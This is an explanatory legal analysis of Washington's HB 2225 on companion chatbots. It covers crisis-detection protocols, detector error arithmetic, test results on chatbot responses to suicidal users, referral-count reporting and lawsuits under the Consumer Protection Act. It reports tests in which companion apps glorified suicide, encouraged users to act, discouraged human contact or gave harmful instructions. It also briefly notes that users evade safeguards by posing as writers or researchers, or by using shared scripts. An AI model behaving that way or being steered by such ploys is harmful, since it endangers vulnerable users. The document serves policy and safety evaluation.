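The protocol must set out "reasonable methods" for identifying users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the law expressly adds eating disorders. The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, "with or without the intent to cause death", so operators must also look for users who hurt themselves but don't want to die. Eating disorders don't fit this definition neatly, since someone with anorexia may not think she is injuring herself, but operators must look for them anyway. Detecting them probably takes separate work. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tests its models on disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm.

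BakerHostetler warns operators that self-harm could also include psychological or emotional harm, which seems to stretch the definition. The legislature's statement of intent mentions "emotional crisis", but the protocol requirements don't. They probably don't cover a user who is having a panic attack but shows no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The protocol must also refer these users to "appropriate crisis resources", including a suicide hotline or crisis text line. Either software or a person may give the response. This requirement doesn't include the word "reasonable". An operator that misses a message can argue that its detection methods were reasonable, but one that detects the message and sends no referral would have less of an excuse.

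An outdated hotline number might not count as an appropriate resource. In a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an old number instead of 988, the current US crisis line, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

Finally, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. This requirement applies even when the user shows no sign of distress, and it has no exception for fiction or research.

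### How a crisis system works

Suppose a user who has been chatting about exams writes, "I don't want to be here any more." She may want to leave her school, or she may be thinking about suicide. Many operators would use a classifier to judge this, which is a small AI model that reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to involve suicide or self-harm. If the estimate passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system responds.

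Anthropic's published protocol describes a system of this kind. When its software detects possible suicidal thoughts, the Claude app shows a banner that directs the user to services such as 988 or the Crisis Text Line. The banner can also appear when a user is worried about a friend or writing fiction about suicide. Anthropic separately trains the model to respond with care and encourage the user to seek human support, so a referral may come from the banner, the chatbot's reply or both.

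Classifiers make mistakes. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content got past the company's blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

A classifier that reads one message at a time can also miss a risk that emerges gradually. A question that looks harmless by itself may indicate risk if the user wrote an hour earlier that she wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect such messages. For risks that span separate chats, another model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

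Some systems also involve other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. If the software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to send the alert. A contact who is alerted learns that self-harm came up but receives no chat details.

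Trusted Contact works only if the user has set it up beforehand and the contact has accepted. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult. Two products that schools provide, Sonar and Alongside, go further. When Common Sense Media simulated crises in them for *AI Mental Health Apps*, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school.

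| Part of the system | What HB 2225 requires | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reasonable methods | The type of software and the threshold for an alert |
| Context from earlier messages | Nothing explicit, though ignoring it might be unreasonable | How far back to look |
| Referral | A response that points to appropriate crisis resources | The wording, the format and whether to repeat it |
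| Escalation to a person | Nothing | Whether staff review chats or contact anyone |
| Harmful content | Reasonable measures to prevent it | Training, filters or both |

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when few users are at risk. For illustration, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

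The detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses the other 150. It also flags 9,985 of the 998,500 people who aren't at risk, so only about 12% of its 11,335 alerts are correct.

The operator can change this balance by moving the threshold. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows also use illustrative error rates.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
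|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 97%, wrongly flags 3% | 1,455 | 45 | 29,955 | 5% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low identifies 105 more people at risk but adds 19,970 false alerts, or about 190 for each extra person. That may be a good trade if an alert only shows a banner, which users who are not at risk can ignore, but it would be a bad one if every alert led to a call to the user's mother. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for referrals and a much higher one for escalation, or have staff check alerts before contacting anyone, as OpenAI does. HB 2225 does not specify an acceptable error rate.

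The 0.15% in the example matches OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), of the share of weekly users who had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The true share of users at risk could be higher, because some never write about it. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It didn't publish its detector's error rates there, but it acknowledged that catching a useful share of such conversations means tolerating some false alarms.

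A detector that checks every message needs a far lower error rate than the example suggests. If users each send 100 harmless messages a week and errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 would flag about 1% of those users each week.

Alerts are more reliable on a service where a larger share of users is at risk. Wysa's *AI detects 82% of mental health app users in crisis* reports that 5.2% of the 19,000 app users studied had a crisis over a year. With that proportion at risk and the example's error rates, about 83% of alerts would be right. Wysa's 82% is instead the share of known crises that the software detected and the user confirmed. Users reported the rest themselves. The total excludes crises that neither the software nor the user reported, so the software may have caught less than 82% of all crises.

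### How chatbots respond in tests

General assistants almost always give a referral when a user plainly mentions suicide, but they differ greatly in what they do if the user refuses it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Each conversation began with a message about suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user refused it, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The scripted user then changed the subject to medieval history.

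The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, but the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Some of the chatbots that soon stopped recommending help still asked whether the user was safe, as these five show.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
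|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

How persistently a chatbot repeats a referral is, by itself, a poor measure of its safety. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost immediately but returned to it in 76.0% of conversations after the change of subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice and rarely asked questions. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, warns of systems that keep repeating one emergency number to a user who is asking for any other option.

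Still, chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer version stopped sooner, though the difference was tiny for Claude.

HB 2225 doesn't specify what should happen after a user declines a referral, so a single referral may be enough. A lawyer could argue that each new expression of suicidal thoughts calls for another referral, but declining a referral isn't a new expression of those thoughts. Oregon's law does specify what should happen after a user declines, and it sets a clinical standard for the response.

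Nepal and colleagues tested the models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build models into their own products. They added no system prompt, so their results may not match what people see in the companies' apps. Common Sense Media (2026) tested the Claude app in March 2026 and found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

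In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five models, 100 times each through the consumer website and 100 times through the API. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% through the API.

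A small operator in Washington, such as a start-up, that builds a companion app on another company's model may not get the safeguards that company built into its own app. The API test is a worst case, since an app's own instructions could make the model safer.

Dedicated companion apps did much worse than most general assistants in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Singapore's media and technology regulator. A language model played six people in crisis, including two teenagers, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The study tested the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. By its measure, the companion apps provided crisis referrals in 5.4% of cases and the general assistants in 82.9%.

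The researchers also counted harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide, confirming a user's hopeless beliefs or discouraging human contact. Replika showed at least five instances in 76.7% of conversations, and a Character.AI therapist character did so in 92.5%. The figure was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. Grok recognised the danger in 85.0% of conversations, so recognising it wasn't enough to prevent harm.

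When the simulated user had moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps glorified or normalised suicide, encouraged the user to act, or gave harmful instructions in 70.8% of conversations. An operator with such results would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent harmful content, as the law requires.

An AI model did the scoring, and the six outside experts checked its definitions but not its individual judgements. The simulated users also reflected Singaporean speech and circumstances. Even so, scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap in referrals.

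Specialised apps also performed poorly in 2025 research. Researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, according to Scienceline. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that 14 of the 29 chatbots never directed the user to emergency services.

Experts don't always agree on what a good response is. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. This disagreement makes it harder for a court to decide whether an operator's methods were reasonable, except in the clearest cases.

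### Long conversations

Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* and promised to strengthen its protections in long chats. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the underlying rates, so it isn't clear how many failures remained.

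In tests published by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 97.2% and 56%. The short and long tests used different situations, so length may not explain the whole gap between their scores. But testing only single messages would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

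Anthropic also had its models continue, from the middle, real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A bad conversation is hard to correct because a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

A chatbot can also fail by withdrawing as a user discloses more signs of suicide risk. Sentio, a therapist-training organisation, found this pattern in OLMo, the only model it tested. The study covered only five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a user could mention seven risk factors.

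### Whether referrals lead people to help

Most people who receive a referral online don't seem to follow it. When Wysa's users confirmed they were in crisis, 2.4% chose to call a helpline. The app also offered them a safety plan and calming exercises, so the others may still have had support.

People are more likely to use a helpline when they can reach it through a one-tap link. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, a Dutch randomised trial, 772 people who had completed an online self-test for suicidal thoughts could go straight to a helpline through a link. Half first saw a short message meant to overcome their reluctance. Of those who saw the message, 33.1% used the link, compared with 35.7% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

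The Dutch message followed the example of an earlier trial in Koko, a mental health app. The review *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* credits Koko with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. This conflicts with the Dutch result, so it isn't clear that addressing people's reluctance to seek help works. Chatbots rarely try to address it. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2.0% of replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

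One obstacle is that many people doubt a hotline would help, and repeating its number doesn't address that doubt. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 49 of 74 people had never called a hotline, and the most common reason for not planning to use one in future was doubt that it would help.

People act on referrals from human counsellors more often. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* followed young users of krisenchat, a text-message counselling service staffed by professionals. Of 247 users, 48.6% reported contacting the service or person their counsellor had recommended. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reports that 44% of suicidal or crisis callers whom a US hotline referred elsewhere later used mental health care. These people had already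 chosen to talk to someone, so they may have been more willing to accept help than a chatbot user who never wanted a referral.

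## What must operators publish about crisis referrals?

An operator must publish details of its crisis protocol, including the safeguards it uses to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It must also publish "the number of crisis referral notifications issued to users in the preceding calendar year". It must post both on its website and in any mobile or web app that offers the chatbot. The bill's original text required only the website.

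The law requires operators to publish this information but not to file it with an agency, although lawyers often describe it as an annual report. BakerHostetler calls it "annual public reporting", and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) uses similar language. Oregon also chose online publication over California's model of reporting to a state office, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

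The law sets no date for updating the number, but the number must cover "the preceding calendar year," so a page that still shows the 2026 figure on January 2, 2028 is out of date. A court would probably allow some time to add up the new total, although the law includes no grace period.

The law doesn't limit the duty to publish to "reasonable measures", so an operator that publishes nothing has broken the law, however good its detector is. But the law doesn't require the information to be "clear and conspicuous", as it does for the notice that the chatbot isn't human, so a link in an app's settings menu might be enough.

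### What the number should include

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Read literally, it requires operators to publish a figure for the preceding calendar year, 2026, on that day. BakerHostetler considers it unclear whether notifications from before the effective date count. An operator could argue that they don't, because the number is one of the details of "the protocols required by this section" and the section required no protocol in 2026. Courts also tend to presume that new laws don't apply to the past, but that presumption may not help the operator much, because the duty to publish would arise only in 2027.

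A company that kept no records in 2026 can't produce an accurate count now. A company also covered by California's *SB 243* should have those records anyway, because that law requires reports starting July 1, 2027, which also cover the preceding calendar year.

It is also unclear whether operators must count notifications to users outside Washington. The law defines an operator by reference to "users in this state" but puts no geographic limit on the word "user". A literal reading therefore includes users everywhere, though a company could argue that a Washington law covers only people in Washington. If a service issued 11,335 notifications and 2% of them went to people in Washington, it could publish either 11,335 or about 227. Unless it said which count it used, nobody could compare its figure with another service's.

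The wording is clearer on repeated messages. It refers to notifications, not people, so ten notifications to one person count as ten. According to AI Standard of Care's *Companion Chatbots*, OpenAI argued in the Raine case that ChatGPT had advised Adam Raine more than 100 times to consult crisis resources. If each of those counted, he alone would have added more than 100 to the total. A chatbot that repeats its advice after every refusal, as Gemini 3.7 Flash usually did in the tests by Nepal and colleagues, could have a far higher count than one that gives it once.

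The law doesn't define "crisis referral notification", so it's unclear whether a recommendation in the chatbot's own words counts as one. If Claude shows a banner and also recommends a helpline in its reply, Anthropic could count one notification or two.

OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes small messages, such as "Help is available" and "Just checking in", that can appear in response to what the user types or to a web page open in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Someone reading an article about suicide could presumably add to the referral count without having expressed any distress.

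The law doesn't require operators to break down the number of notifications by age, and an operator that doesn't check ages couldn't do so reliably. If an operator reports 5,000 notifications, parents won't know whether most went to teenagers or adults.

### Why a low count can hide a worse detector

Suppose two services each have 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. Service A uses the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Service B's detector catches 50% of people at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Each service sends one notification to each person it flags.

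| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk users notified | 1,350 | 750 |
| At-risk users missed | 150 | 750 |
| Other users notified | 9,985 | 999 |
| Published count | 11,335 | 1,749 |

The two services have the same number of users at risk, but Service B misses five times as many of them as Service A. A parent comparing the published counts would probably still think Service B was safer, or at least that fewer of its users were in trouble. Service B also sends a higher share of its notifications to the right people, 43% against 12% for Service A. Readers could see the problem only from the number of missed users, which the law doesn't require operators to publish.

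The count is also a poor measure of need. If the number of people at risk on Service A doubled to 3,000, its count would rise by only 12%, to 12,670, because most of its notifications go to people who aren't at risk. But if Service A switched to the low threshold from the earlier example, the count would nearly triple, to 31,410, with no change in its users. Operators adjust their thresholds, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

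Service B could publish a higher count than Service A without reaching anyone new. If it sent seven notifications to each person it flagged, its published count would be 12,243.

Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, expects operators to struggle to report accurately because language models often miss passive suicidal thoughts, such as wondering about death without a plan. In one test Hanson describes, a chatbot treated such a remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, so a published count of referrals would not include that conversation.

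Still, a very low number from a large service would be informative. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, a service with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 people a week showing explicit signs of risk. Other services may attract different people, but if one of that size reported only 40 notifications in a year, the gap would need an explanation.

### What would make the count informative

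An operator could add further figures voluntarily, since nothing in HB 2225 prevents it.

| Further figure | What it would help a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Active users, in Washington and in total | How common notifications are, and where |
| Number of different people notified | Whether a high count comes from repeated messages |
| Notifications by type and trigger | How many followed a user's own distress and how many followed fiction or concern for a friend |
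| Share of at-risk users the detector misses | The failures that the count hides |
| Share of notifications sent to people not at risk | How many are false alarms |
| Known minors, known adults and users of unknown age | Whether young people are receiving referrals |
| Changes to thresholds or definitions | Whether one year's figure is comparable with the last |
| Number of people who opened a helpline link | Whether users act on the notifications |
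| Times the chatbot raised suicide first | Whether the chatbot is itself a source of risk |

An earlier version of California's bill would have required operators to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis. It would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary. The enacted reporting section instead requires the number of referrals and a description of the protocols.

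The share of at-risk users that a detector misses would be the most valuable figure. It would also be the hardest to obtain, because the operator doesn't know who those users are. The operator could have clinicians read conversations from a random sample of users, but if 0.15% of users are at risk, a sample of 10,000 would include only about 15 of them. Testing the detector on conversations that experts have already labelled is cheaper, but the result depends on how closely those conversations resemble real ones.

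Reading real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. Hanson points out that a conclusion about someone's mental state counts as health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act, which restricts what companies can do with it. Even counting how many people received notifications, rather than how many notifications were sent, requires keeping some record of who received one.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a possible way around this from a March 2026 workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Participants broadly agreed that it wasn't enough for companies to grade their own systems by their own standards. They wanted shared benchmarks, and a recurring proposal was for a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers.

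None of these figures would measure deaths prevented. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. Even a perfect detector of high risk would therefore mostly flag people who were going to survive. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists measuring the outcomes that matter as one of the field's challenges.

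### What companies already publish

Several companies have published protocols, some because California's law requires it, and the level of detail varies a good deal. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) describes what the company's chatbot, Pi, does after detecting suicidal content, including directing the user to local crisis services and sometimes pausing the conversation. It doesn't explain how the detection works.

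The protocol in CHAI's *Safety Center* consists of two short paragraphs. The companion app scans every user message for self-harm content and, if it finds any, either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. A user who expresses an intent to self-harm gets a notification about crisis services.

Anthropic's protocol is more detailed and explains which kinds of conversation trigger the banner and which services the banner offers. None of the three protocols includes a count of referrals or mentions eating disorders. Washington requires a protocol to cover eating disorders, so all three companies would need to add them if the law applies to their chatbots.

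Replika's help page on crises is much less detailed. It tells users to leave the app and call emergency services or a hotline. This advice is reasonable, but the page wouldn't satisfy HB 2225 by itself because it doesn't describe a method for detecting crises.

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public documents of six AI companies as of February 2026. All except DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had some public policy on suicide and self-harm. The companies were less consistent in documenting how they detected and responded to these risks and how they judged success.

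Some companies publish test results, which come closer to the error rates missing from the referral count. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. This is a kind of false-alarm rate for the model's own replies. The crisis banner, however, depends on a separate classifier, and Anthropic gave no error rates for it in that post.

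### What transparency reports have achieved elsewhere

Social media companies' reports on content moderation show how misleading a simple count can be. A 2017 German law required large platforms to report every six months on complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 items, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000.

Facebook's complaint count was low because the company had made its complaint form under Germany's law hard to find and left out complaints that people made through its ordinary reporting tool. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for publishing an incomplete report.

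The reports made the discrepancy easy to see, but a regulator had to act on it, and the regulator needed a view on which complaints the company should have counted. Washington's attorney general could do the same, though HB 2225 doesn't assign anyone to check the figures. The California Department of Public Health plans to review the data that operators submit and use it for policy recommendations.

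The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms that moderate content with automated tools to publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate, as well as counts. The European Commission has also issued common templates so that companies report in the same categories. Washington has neither requirement. It is hard to show that any of this reporting has made platforms safer, because a company can improve its reports without improving its moderation.

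### Could a detailed protocol help people evade it?

Someone might learn from a published protocol how to avoid a referral. For example, if an operator disclosed that its detector excludes fiction, a user in crisis could claim to be writing a novel.

People already get past chatbots' safeguards without a published protocol. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who did so while suicidal by claiming to be a student doing research. A clinician told Psychiatric Times (2025) that suicidal people share scripts online that instruct a chatbot never to refer them to professionals. A general description of the safeguards would add little to what these users have learned by trial and error, but an exact threshold or a list of trigger phrases would add more.

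HB 2225 requires operators to publish "details" but doesn't specify how many, and it has no exception for information that could help people get around the safeguards. An operator would probably comply by describing what its system looks for and what happens next, while keeping the exact settings private. Anthropic's protocol does roughly this. It may also discourage people from trying to avoid detection by presenting messages as fiction, because it warns that fiction about suicide can trigger the banner too.

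Publishing a protocol can also make people more willing to ask for help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear that the police will come or that a hospital will hold them against their will. A protocol that explains whether staff read chats and whom they might contact would let users know the consequences before confiding. For example, OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

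Publishing error rates is much less likely to help users evade the safeguards than publishing a description of them. A user who knows that a detector misses one person in ten still doesn't know how to avoid detection. HB 2225 nevertheless requires operators to publish the description and lets them keep the error rates private.

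## Who can sue, and what can they win?

The attorney general can sue any operator that breaks HB 2225, and so can a person who lost money because of the violation. A family that wins can recover its losses, possibly tripled, and its legal fees. It can't use HB 2225 to seek compensation for a child's distress, injury or death, and would have to sue for those under other law.

### Enforcement through the Consumer Protection Act

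HB 2225 sets no fines or damages of its own. Its only enforcement section makes every violation "an unfair or deceptive act in trade or commerce" under the Consumer Protection Act (CPA), the state's general statute against dishonest business practices. Lawyers call this a per se violation because breaching one statute automatically counts as breaching another.

When the legislature passed the CPA in 1961, only the attorney general could sue under it, according to Justice Gordon McCloud (2026) in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*. Legislators added private suits in 1970 to encourage individuals to help enforce the act. A private plaintiff must prove the five elements set out in the Washington Supreme Court's *Hangman Ridge Training Stables, Inc. v. Safeco Title Ins. Co.* (1986).

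| What the plaintiff must prove | Does HB 2225 settle it? |
|---|---|
| An unfair or deceptive act or practice | Yes, once the plaintiff proves a violation of HB 2225 |
| The act occurred in trade or commerce | Yes |
| The act affects the public interest | Yes |
| An injury to the plaintiff's business or property | No |
| The act caused the injury | No |

The first three can be hard to prove in an ordinary case. Without the per se rule, a parent would have to persuade a court that a missed hourly notice was unfair or deceptive, and that it mattered to the public as well as to one family. Under HB 2225, the parent can prove all three just by showing that the operator owed the notice and didn't give it. A violation is harder to prove where the law requires "reasonable measures", because the plaintiff will probably need the operator's internal records to show what it tried.

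### Why the injury has to be financial

The CPA lets a person sue only if they were "injured in [their] business or property", and Washington courts don't count harm to a person's body or mind. The leading case is the Washington Supreme Court's *Ambach v. French* (2009). Teresa Ambach went to a surgeon with neck pain and a numb arm, and he operated on her shoulder. She sued over the extra cost of surgery compared with other treatment. The court held that the CPA doesn't cover costs that result from a personal injury, because they can't be separated from the injury itself.

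Suppose a chatbot encourages a 16-year-old to cut himself and his parents pay for a year of therapy. The therapy bills are a financial loss, but they result from a personal injury, so *Ambach* probably rules them out. The same reasoning would exclude funeral costs.

The court made the requirement stricter on April 2, 2026, nine days after Ferguson signed HB 2225. Shawnna Montes had bought leggings for $6 because the retailer Aéropostale advertised them as marked down from $12.50, a price it had almost never charged. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that the advertising was deceptive, but ruled against her because she had received leggings worth what she paid. The vote was six to three, according to Perkins Coie's *Reference Pricing Not Actionable Under Washington Law Per State Supreme Court Decision* (2026). Gordon McCloud wrote that a buyer has an economic loss if the product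 is objectively different from what the seller advertised, or less valuable, but that "disappointed expectations" aren't enough.

Chief Justice Stephens, dissenting from Gordon McCloud's opinion, thought it was enough that the deception led Montes to spend money she would otherwise have kept. On that view, a parent could sue for the subscription price of a companion app if she would not have subscribed knowing that it flirted with children. Under the majority's rule, she must also show that the app differed from what the company advertised or was worth less.

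She may be able to do that. The majority relied on *Williams v. Lifestyle Lift* (2013), a state Court of Appeals decision. A patient had paid for a facelift advertised as minimally invasive but received traditional surgery, with the side effects the advertisements said she would avoid. The court held that a jury could treat the price as a consumer injury even though the operation had also injured her physically. A family that paid for a chatbot advertised as safe for teenagers, and got one that produced sexual dialogue, could make much the same argument. If it won, it would recover the price of the service but no damages for any harm the dialogue caused the child.

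If the operator never advertised its safeguards, the family's argument is harder to make. The family could say that any customer expects a lawful product and that a chatbot is worth less without a crisis protocol. The operator would answer that the family wanted a chatbot and got one. *Montes* concerned leggings, which are interchangeable, and the majority limited some of its reasoning to goods of that kind, so a court could treat a chatbot differently.

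A second exception concerns insurance. Justia's *Peoples v. United Servs. Auto. Ass'n (Majority)* describes two policyholders who accused their insurers of wrongly refusing to pay medical bills under their personal injury coverage. The Washington Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2019. Federal courts had been relying on *Ambach* to reject these claims, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act*. The case probably won't help many chatbot users, because the policyholders had paid for a right to the money, while a subscriber has paid only for access to a service.

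The injury rule leaves out many of the people the law is meant to protect. A teenager who uses a free chatbot has paid nothing, so she probably can't sue even if the operator breaks every rule on minors. Her position improves if she spends money, because one of the eight manipulative techniques is asking users to buy something to keep the relationship going. If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old that it can stay her friend only if she buys a $15 virtual gift, the violation has caused her a $15 loss. The amount doesn't matter, since Gordon McCloud confirms that an injury can be minimal or temporary.

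### Linking the loss to the violation

The plaintiff must also show that the violation caused the loss. In *Young v. Toyota* (Washington Supreme Court, 2020), a man had bought a truck that Toyota wrongly advertised as having an outside temperature display on its mirror. He lost because he didn't prove that the mistake led him to buy it.

Timing could therefore decide many claims under HB 2225. If a father subscribes in March and the chatbot misses a notice in June, the missed notice can't have caused him to subscribe. He could argue that he would have cancelled if the notices had appeared, but few people would cancel a companion app because it reminded them that it was artificial. A girl would have a stronger claim if she tried to delete her account, the chatbot replied "I'll be so alone without you", and she renewed for six months, because the plea is one of the listed techniques and her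 payment followed directly from it.

A person who paid for a chatbot can sue even if someone else used it, so a parent can claim for a subscription that only the child used. This follows from *Panag v. Farmers* (2009), available from FindLaw. A debt collector in that case argued that only a consumer, or someone in a business relationship with the defendant, could sue under Washington's Consumer Protection Act (CPA), and the state Supreme Court rejected that limit.

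A rival company might also have a claim, because HB 2225 makes each violation an "unfair method of competition" as well as an unfair act. For example, if a company removes messages that plead with users not to leave its companion app, and then loses customers to a competitor that still sends such messages, it could argue that the competitor's violation injured its business. It would have to prove that the customers left for that reason.

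### What a family could recover

Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.090*, a plaintiff can sue for actual damages, a court order to stop the violations, or both, and can recover the costs of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee. The judge can choose to increase the damages to as much as three times the actual loss. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.86 RCW* (2023) gives the plaintiff four years from when the claim arises to sue for damages.

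Suppose a family paid $20 a month for a year for a companion app advertised as safe for teenagers. The operator knew their daughter was 14 but did nothing to prevent sexual dialogue. The award would depend on what the court thought the service was worth.

| What the court finds | Actual damages | Maximum if the judge triples them |
|---|---|---|
| The service was worth nothing to the family | $240 | $720 |
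| The service was worth $5 a month | $180 | $540 |
| The service was as advertised and worth $20 a month | None, so the claim fails | None |

HB 2225 sets no minimum award, unlike the laws of California and Oregon. Morgan Lewis notes that the law provides no statutory damages, which are fixed sums a plaintiff can recover without proving the size of the loss.

A share of the winnings in a $240 case wouldn't cover a lawyer's time, so the fee award matters more than the damages. If a lawyer reasonably spent 50 hours on the case at $400 an hour, the operator could owe $20,000 in fees on top of the family's $720. That gives operators a reason to settle small claims they expect to lose. The family recovers no fees unless it proves all five elements, which was the issue in *Hangman Ridge*.

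The tripling has a $25,000 cap, which lawyers describe differently. Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* says it limits only the extra damages, not the actual damages. *First Washington My Health My Data Act Class Action Lawsuit Filed* (Harris and Taylor, 2025) applies the cap to each injured person, while Stephens's dissent in *Montes* describes it as a limit for each violation. The cap does not affect a family claiming $240, but it would affect a rival company that proved $100,000 in lost sales. On Terms.Law's reading, that company could recover at most $125,000.

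### Claims over an injury or death

A family whose child was hurt or died would have to sue for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or under product liability law, which covers unsafe products. These claims can include the losses that the CPA leaves out, and the families suing OpenAI rely on claims like these.

HB 2225 may still help these families. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said the law would be "blood in the water for the plaintiffs' bar", according to GeekWire's *As Washington state’s AI task force winds down* (2026). He said this was partly because courts could treat a violation as "negligence per se", meaning a plaintiff who proved the violation wouldn't need to prove carelessness separately.

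That probably overstates the effect. Under another Washington statute, RCW 5.40.050, breach of a statutory duty is only evidence of negligence, with a few exceptions unrelated to chatbots. A jury could consider an operator's lack of a crisis protocol but wouldn't have to find the operator negligent. The family would also need to show that a protocol might have prevented the death, which is difficult because few people seem to follow online referrals.

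A 2026 Washington bill on liability for suicides linked to AI failed, but legislators may return to the issue. GeekWire reports that Representative Clyde Shavers, the sponsor of HB 1170, has said he wants to spend the next session on liability for harm from AI.

### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, so a company that could ignore one family's claim would have to take the combined claim seriously. If 10,000 Washington subscribers each lost $240, their losses would total $2.4 million, and a judge could triple that to $7.2 million.

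*Montes* was a proposed class action on behalf of Washington customers who bought goods that Aéropostale advertised as discounted. Morgan Lewis' *Washington State Supreme Court Clarifies Injury Plaintiffs Must Show* (2026) advises companies to use the ruling to oppose future classes by questioning whether the plaintiffs have a measurable loss.

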